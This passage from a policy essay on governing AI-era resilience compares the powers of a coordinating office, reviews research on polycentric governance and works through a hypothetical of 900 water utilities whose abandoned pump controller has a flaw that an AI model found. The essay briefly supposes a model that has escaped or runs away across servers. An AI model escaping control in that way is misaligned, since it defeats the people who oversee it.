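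| To convene | Call operators, developers and agencies together | Well-connected firms dominate, and meetings replace work | Agreeing who phones whom in a crisis |
| To set standards | Define what counts as a proper drill | One mistaken rule spreads to everybody | Screening DNA orders |
| To spend | Pay for drills, repairs and research | Money goes to friends, and recipients stop criticising | Fitting manual controls at small water companies |
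| To command | Order a cloud company to switch off machines | A wrong order does harm before anyone can appeal | Stopping a model that has escaped |

How dangerous a power is probably depends at least as much on its breadth and how long it lasts as on its kind. Ranking these powers by kind, from harmless to dangerous, is about right for convening, since anyone can walk out of a meeting, but it badly underrates information. An office that can order each hospital to hold one drill a year has a power of command, but misusing it would do little more than waste a day. A leaked list of every unrepaired flaw in the country's pumps could be a disaster, even if the office that held it had no power to command anyone.

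It also matters which powers one office combines. A hospital will more readily admit that it failed a drill if the inspector has no say over its next grant. And if one office could both stop a dangerous AI model and judge whether hospitals were ready to work without it, the office could avoid a politically awkward shutdown by saying that the hospitals needed more time.

Most resilience work requires little power to give orders. Tracing the cause of an incident takes money for analysts and access to records. Weakest-link tasks such as DNA screening need an enforced standard, but a court or an existing regulator can enforce it. Broad emergency orders are necessary mainly when a response must come within hours and one company's refusal would defeat everyone else's efforts, as with the escaped model.

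### The case for many centres

American reformers had a similar argument about cities in the 1950s. One metropolitan area might contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts with overlapping borders, and many experts wanted to merge them under a single government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) that this arrangement might already be a working system. They called such a system polycentric because it has many formally independent centres of decision that take account of one another. The centres may compete, sign contracts, cooperate, or take their disputes to a central body. People who cite the idea against any kind of central authority tend to forget that it allows for a central body to settle disputes.

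Elinor Ostrom, who later won the Nobel memorial prize in economics, tested the idea on the police in the 1970s. Reformers at the time assumed that large departments gave better value. Ostrom's teams compared police service on several measures in similar neighbourhoods, some served by a small local force and others by a big city department. They did this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated it in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which the large department outperformed the small ones.

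Ostrom and colleagues also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that two police departments seldom provided the same service to the same residents. Areas with many forces serving the public directly tended to be more efficient. So did areas where only a few bodies ran radio communications and crime laboratories.

That pattern suits much resilience work. An engineer who knows a town's pumps should fit the manual controls there, while one laboratory can study a faulty AI agent for every town. The pattern works less well for failures that spread. An insecure network can bring down the networks connected to it, whereas a badly run police force in one suburb doesn't disable the patrol cars in the next.

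Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries more about tyranny than about value for money. In a 2023 essay, he proposed speeding up the development of technologies that favour defence and that no central authority has to control. A classroom air filter, for example, removes viruses no matter who released them, so the school doesn't need a ministry to tell it which visitors are dangerous. Manual pump controls have the same advantage. But a preference for decentralised tools doesn't settle who buys the filter for a school that can't afford one.

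The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have turned a similar preference into a position on AI policy. Their earlier Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, made resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency decree against releasing certain models would do all three.

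Narayanan and Kapoor object that such a ban depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the ban, and a government would need ever wider control over what people may build and publish to keep it working. They would rather spread defences across society, for example by paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies' products.

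Narayanan and Kapoor admit that building resilience is hard. A government has to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies, set up early warning systems and send information quickly to whoever needs it. They don't think the American federal government is known for doing these things well, and they suspect that this is why presidential orders look so appealing.

Their list of government tasks is long, though, and uses four of the five powers, all except command. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument against extraordinary intervention and still want an owner for resilience, as long as the owner had little power to give orders. They also count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but that is less attractive to a water company that has to pay instead.

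### When several bodies share one job

*The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa* (Lieberman, 2011) identifies a practical problem with dividing governance among many centres. Evan Lieberman, a political scientist, surveyed local councillors in the Eastern Cape province, conducted interviews in four municipalities, and used a national survey of South African adults. His interviewees included clinic managers, charity workers, religious leaders and traditional healers, who all had some part in dealing with HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases.

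Some areas had both municipal and provincial local clinics, which duplicated some services and clashed over money because the provincial clinics usually had more. Municipalities ran programmes with funds from higher levels of government, which made it hard to hire long-term staff. Charities complained about losing time to paperwork for foreign donors. Some needs could still go unmet even with all these bodies at work.

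The public was also confused about who did what. Provincial governments led on health, but South Africans overwhelmingly believed that HIV/AIDS was mainly the national government's responsibility. Donors and civil society played very large roles, but fewer than a fifth of Eastern Cape residents named them as appropriate authorities. Voters can't do much to improve a provincial government's work if they blame the national government for its failures.

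In *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, a summary of the research, Lieberman complains that policymakers treat coordination as a tool when it is really a goal, a point that deserves attention from anyone who drafts AI policy. Telling rival organisations to cooperate is like taking children to a candy store and telling them to pick the healthiest snacks. It could work, but only with strong incentives and penalties.

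These findings seem to contradict Elinor Ostrom's, but the two systems divided work differently. Each American police force mostly had its own territory, and residents presumably knew which one to call. In the Eastern Cape, many bodies did the same job in the same place. The police studies are good evidence for having many owners with clear boundaries between them, but much weaker evidence for letting five agencies share one task. Lieberman's study covers a single province and is openly exploratory, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings.

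Wider reviews fit it reasonably well. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 112 articles, many of them about water or climate. Nearly a dozen found that having many centres of authority gave people room to experiment and learn. But at least a dozen linked it to higher coordination costs, at least eight found weak accountability, and at least seven found that it could shut out marginalised groups. Several studies found that such systems coped well with shocks if their members had effective ways to coordinate and exchange information, but did not adapt well without them.

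These counts are a rough guide at best, because researchers tend to write about cases that interest them. Baldwin and colleagues also point out that most of the studies covered two years or less. That is a serious limitation here, because preparations tend to decay during the long periods between emergencies. Polycentric governance has many admirers in climate policy, but Tobin, Huitema and Kellner (2024) say in *The Empirical Realities of Polycentric Climate Governance* that researchers have seldom tested whether it helps and that it may do harm in some contexts.

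Health emergencies are a closer comparison for AI resilience. Sasie, Alava and colleagues (2026) mapped 77 sources in *Governance, coordination, and accountability in public health emergency preparedness and response*. Overlapping mandates tended to accompany late and poorly coordinated responses, while clear legal mandates and routine performance reviews accompanied stronger preparedness. Sasie and colleagues did not assess whether these relationships were causal. Centralised systems did not consistently perform better. Studies of Hurricane Katrina described both confusion over roles and a centralised system that responded poorly to local needs.

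### What a single centre gains and loses

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares governing AI through one international body with governing it through several. Much of its reasoning also applies within a country.

A single body saves everyone money, because nobody has to attend ten sets of meetings and ten secretariats don't have to compete for the same few AI experts. It can also stop organisations from undoing each other's work. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damage it. Hydrofluorocarbons are also potent greenhouse gases, and for decades no one had the authority to settle the conflict between ozone and climate policy. AI could easily lead to similar conflicts. A cybersecurity agency might tell hospitals to install every patch within a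 day while a health regulator told them never to run untested software near patients.

Central bodies, however, take a long time to set up. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 needed 91 months in the trade round that began in 1986. Central bodies may also be hard to change once they exist. If one fails, everything it is responsible for fails with it, and if it performs poorly but survives, it can block a better replacement. Britain's lead departments have also been somewhat hard to change, keeping their role in the largest emergencies after a public inquiry called for ending it.

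Industry capture is a risk whether there is one centre or many. With a single centre, lobbyists have only one body to influence. With twenty, only rich companies can afford to send someone to all of them, and a patients' group will miss most of the meetings.

Cihon and colleagues also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which strict rules discourage countries from joining and loose rules achieve little. This is a smaller problem within a single country, because a legislature can require hospitals and water companies to take part, but it remains a large one when a runaway model is on servers in several countries.

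They conclude that the outcome depends on the central body's exact design, and that a bad one could be worse than having none. This seems correct. Asking whether there should be one centre or many is too coarse, because an agency can be the only body accountable for a task and still hold just two of the five powers.

### Answerable without commanding everyone

Legislators can limit an owner's power in several ways, each of which has a cost.

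Lawmakers can make powers expire. A law might limit emergency orders to 14 days each and require a new vote after five years to keep the power to issue them. But useful powers can also lapse by accident, as CISA's authority over chemical plants did. Expiry therefore suits emergency orders much better than routine work such as inspections, which shouldn't end because the Senate was too busy to renew them. An order to switch off machines should lapse unless someone justifies it again.

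They can also split the functions. One body might keep the list of weaknesses, another hand out the grants, and a third issue any orders. But this divides responsibility among more bodies, which is what lets everyone escape blame in the first place. To avoid that, the law should still name one body that must explain the overall result to the legislature, including what other bodies got wrong. That body will be in an uncomfortable position and will want the right to criticize the others publicly.

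An owner can influence organisations it doesn't control if they must comply with its recommendations or explain why they won't. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't make safety rules. But when it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. An AI resilience office could have the same right to an answer from hospitals, software suppliers and other agencies. The duty works best on organisations that care about their reputation, and a water utility with two employees may not reply.

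Independent auditors usually look for misuse of power and money. For resilience, they should also look for powers that an owner has not used. An auditor instructed to do so could have reported the Transportation Security Administration's unused authority over pipelines years before the Colonial Pipeline attack.

Finally, the law can name a default owner, who has the job until somebody better accepts it. Britain does this when a household energy supplier goes out of business. The regulator, Ofgem, appoints another supplier to take over the customers, and energy users pay part of the extra cost through their bills. The customers keep their electricity even while the cause of the failure is in dispute. A default owner for AI failures would have a good reason to look for a more suitable owner early on, since it would otherwise have to keep the job. But others may do less if they know the default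 owner will deal with whatever they neglect.

### Nine hundred water utilities

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a security researcher's AI model finds a flaw in a controller, the small computer that starts pumps and opens valves. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the controller over the internet take it over. Nine hundred small American water utilities use this controller. Its maker closed two years ago, so nobody is left to write a patch, and the customer list has disappeared.

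A laboratory could develop a filter that blocks the attack for $900,000. Fitting it would take an engineer a day at each utility and cost $2,000, or $1.8 million for all 900. If the utilities split the total cost equally, each would pay $3,000. New controllers would cost each utility $40,000, or $36 million in total. The filter is clearly the better bargain for now, but no utility will spend $900,000 developing it for the other 899.

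The table assumes each design works roughly as its supporters hope. It adds one variation, a mutual insurer for water utilities modelled on the nuclear industry's.

| Design | Who is told? | Who pays? | Who acts? | Who answers? | What new power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangements in late 2026 | Gold Eagle and CISA, then utilities they can identify | Each utility | Each utility, if it chooses | The utility, to its customers | None |
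| AI sector led by CISA | CISA | Each utility | Each utility, if it chooses | CISA, but only for the AI industry | Perhaps standards for AI companies |
| EPA with stronger powers | The EPA, then utilities through the states | Each utility, unless Congress helps | Each utility, under orders | The EPA, to Congress | To command water systems |
| Central coordinator | The coordinator | Whichever agency it persuades | That agency | The coordinator, to the president | To direct agencies |
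| Risk register | The named owner | The entry's budget | The owner, with the utilities | The owner, to its reviewer and Congress | Whatever the entry grants |
| Scenario Response Registry | Organisations whose plans cover it | Each of them, plus any bond from the maker | Whoever promised to | Each of them, to the registrar | To see plans and collect bonds |
| Mutual insurer for utilities | The insurer, then its members | Members, through premiums | Each utility, to keep its cover | The utility, to the insurer | A private body can set terms |
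| Developers' standards authority | Member developers | Nobody, for the pumps | Developers, by limiting their models | The authority, to its members | Private standards for AI |
| Liability alone | Nobody in particular | Whoever loses in court | Utilities that fear a lawsuit | Utilities, to the court | None |
| Compensation pool | Nobody in particular | AI developers, after any damage | Nobody beforehand | The pool, to its regulator | To charge developers |
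| A combination | CISA, then the EPA, states and utilities | A federal fund | A laboratory, then local engineers | The EPA, to Congress | Short disconnection orders |

The designs that focus on the AI industry do worst. An AI model found the flaw, but the flaw is in an old pump controller, so neither the controller's maker nor the utilities would belong to an AI sector. A standards authority could persuade developers to make their models less helpful to hackers. That would give the utilities more time to respond, but all 900 controllers would still be exposed.

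Liability works poorly here because the obvious defendant no longer exists. A compensation pool might pay the victims, but AI developers would argue, with some justification, that their models hadn't built the controller. Neither liability nor a pool would get a filter fitted before an attack.

The scenario registry depends on which scenarios people thought of beforehand. If the library had included the closure of a supplier, the registrar could have noticed that nobody had promised to repair the supplier's products. A bond could also have paid for the filter after the company closed. American coal-mining companies have to post bonds so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt, and makers of pump controllers could have been required to post similar ones.

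The mutual insurer works better than one might expect because most small water utilities, like nuclear operators, have a local monopoly and lose nothing by letting one another's engineers inspect their pumps. The insurer could charge members $1,000 each to develop the filter and refuse cover to anyone who didn't fit it. But one town's polluted water wouldn't threaten the other 899 utilities the way a meltdown threatens every nuclear plant, so they probably wouldn't set up the insurer without a law.

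Giving the EPA stronger powers makes it clearest who is responsible for the result, but those powers alone would let the agency order 900 utilities to install a filter that nobody had developed. A central coordinator could find a laboratory quickly if the problem got its attention, but that is far from certain when AI models are finding so many flaws. A risk register could work very well if someone had written an entry for abandoned equipment and funded it.

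#### How a combination would work

The combination takes one or two features from several designs and adds the safeguards.

1. The researcher tells CISA, which scans the internet for exposed controllers and uses its existing subpoena power to identify their owners. CISA keeps the list and shares only what others need.
2. The EPA becomes the default owner, because the equipment serves water systems and its maker has gone. It must report to Congress on how many utilities remain unprotected.
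3. A fund that Congress set up in advance pays the laboratory and the engineers, $2.7 million in all. Officials outside the EPA approve the payments.
4. Engineers fit the filter at 20 utilities first, in case it has a fault of its own. Thirty engineers could then cover the other 880 in about six weeks.
5. Each utility has to accept the filter or explain why it doesn't need one.

Suppose 780 utilities accept, 80 give a good explanation, such as never having connected the controller to the internet, and 40 don't reply. State regulators could then order those 40 to disconnect their controllers for up to 14 days while someone visits. Only 40 of the 900 utilities would be subject to orders, and the EPA wouldn't have the power to issue them. GAO could check afterwards whether the EPA had missed anyone and whether any state had used its orders as an excuse to interfere in something else.

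This arrangement beats the single designs because they tend to lack different things. The EPA has a duty but no filter, the insurer has a way to raise money but no members, and CISA can find the controllers but can't make anyone fix them. The arrangement also follows the division of labour in Elinor Ostrom's police studies, where one laboratory served everybody and local people did the work on site.

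This arrangement is slower than a single commander would be. If CISA, the EPA, the fund and the states each took three days to pass the matter on, 12 days would go by before an engineer set out. That may be acceptable when only one researcher knows about the flaw. If attackers were already using it, state regulators should be able to order disconnections on the first day and justify them afterwards. They would still need to be careful, because a utility that can't run its pumps by hand could lose its water supply if it disconnected.

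The weakest part of the plan is the list of who uses the equipment. CISA can find a controller that is visible from the internet, but it would probably miss one behind a modem that a contractor switches on once a month. An inventory of who uses which equipment, compiled while the maker was still in business, would have been cheap and would have required no power to give orders. But it would also have identified 900 towns with the same vulnerability, so whoever kept it would have needed very good security.
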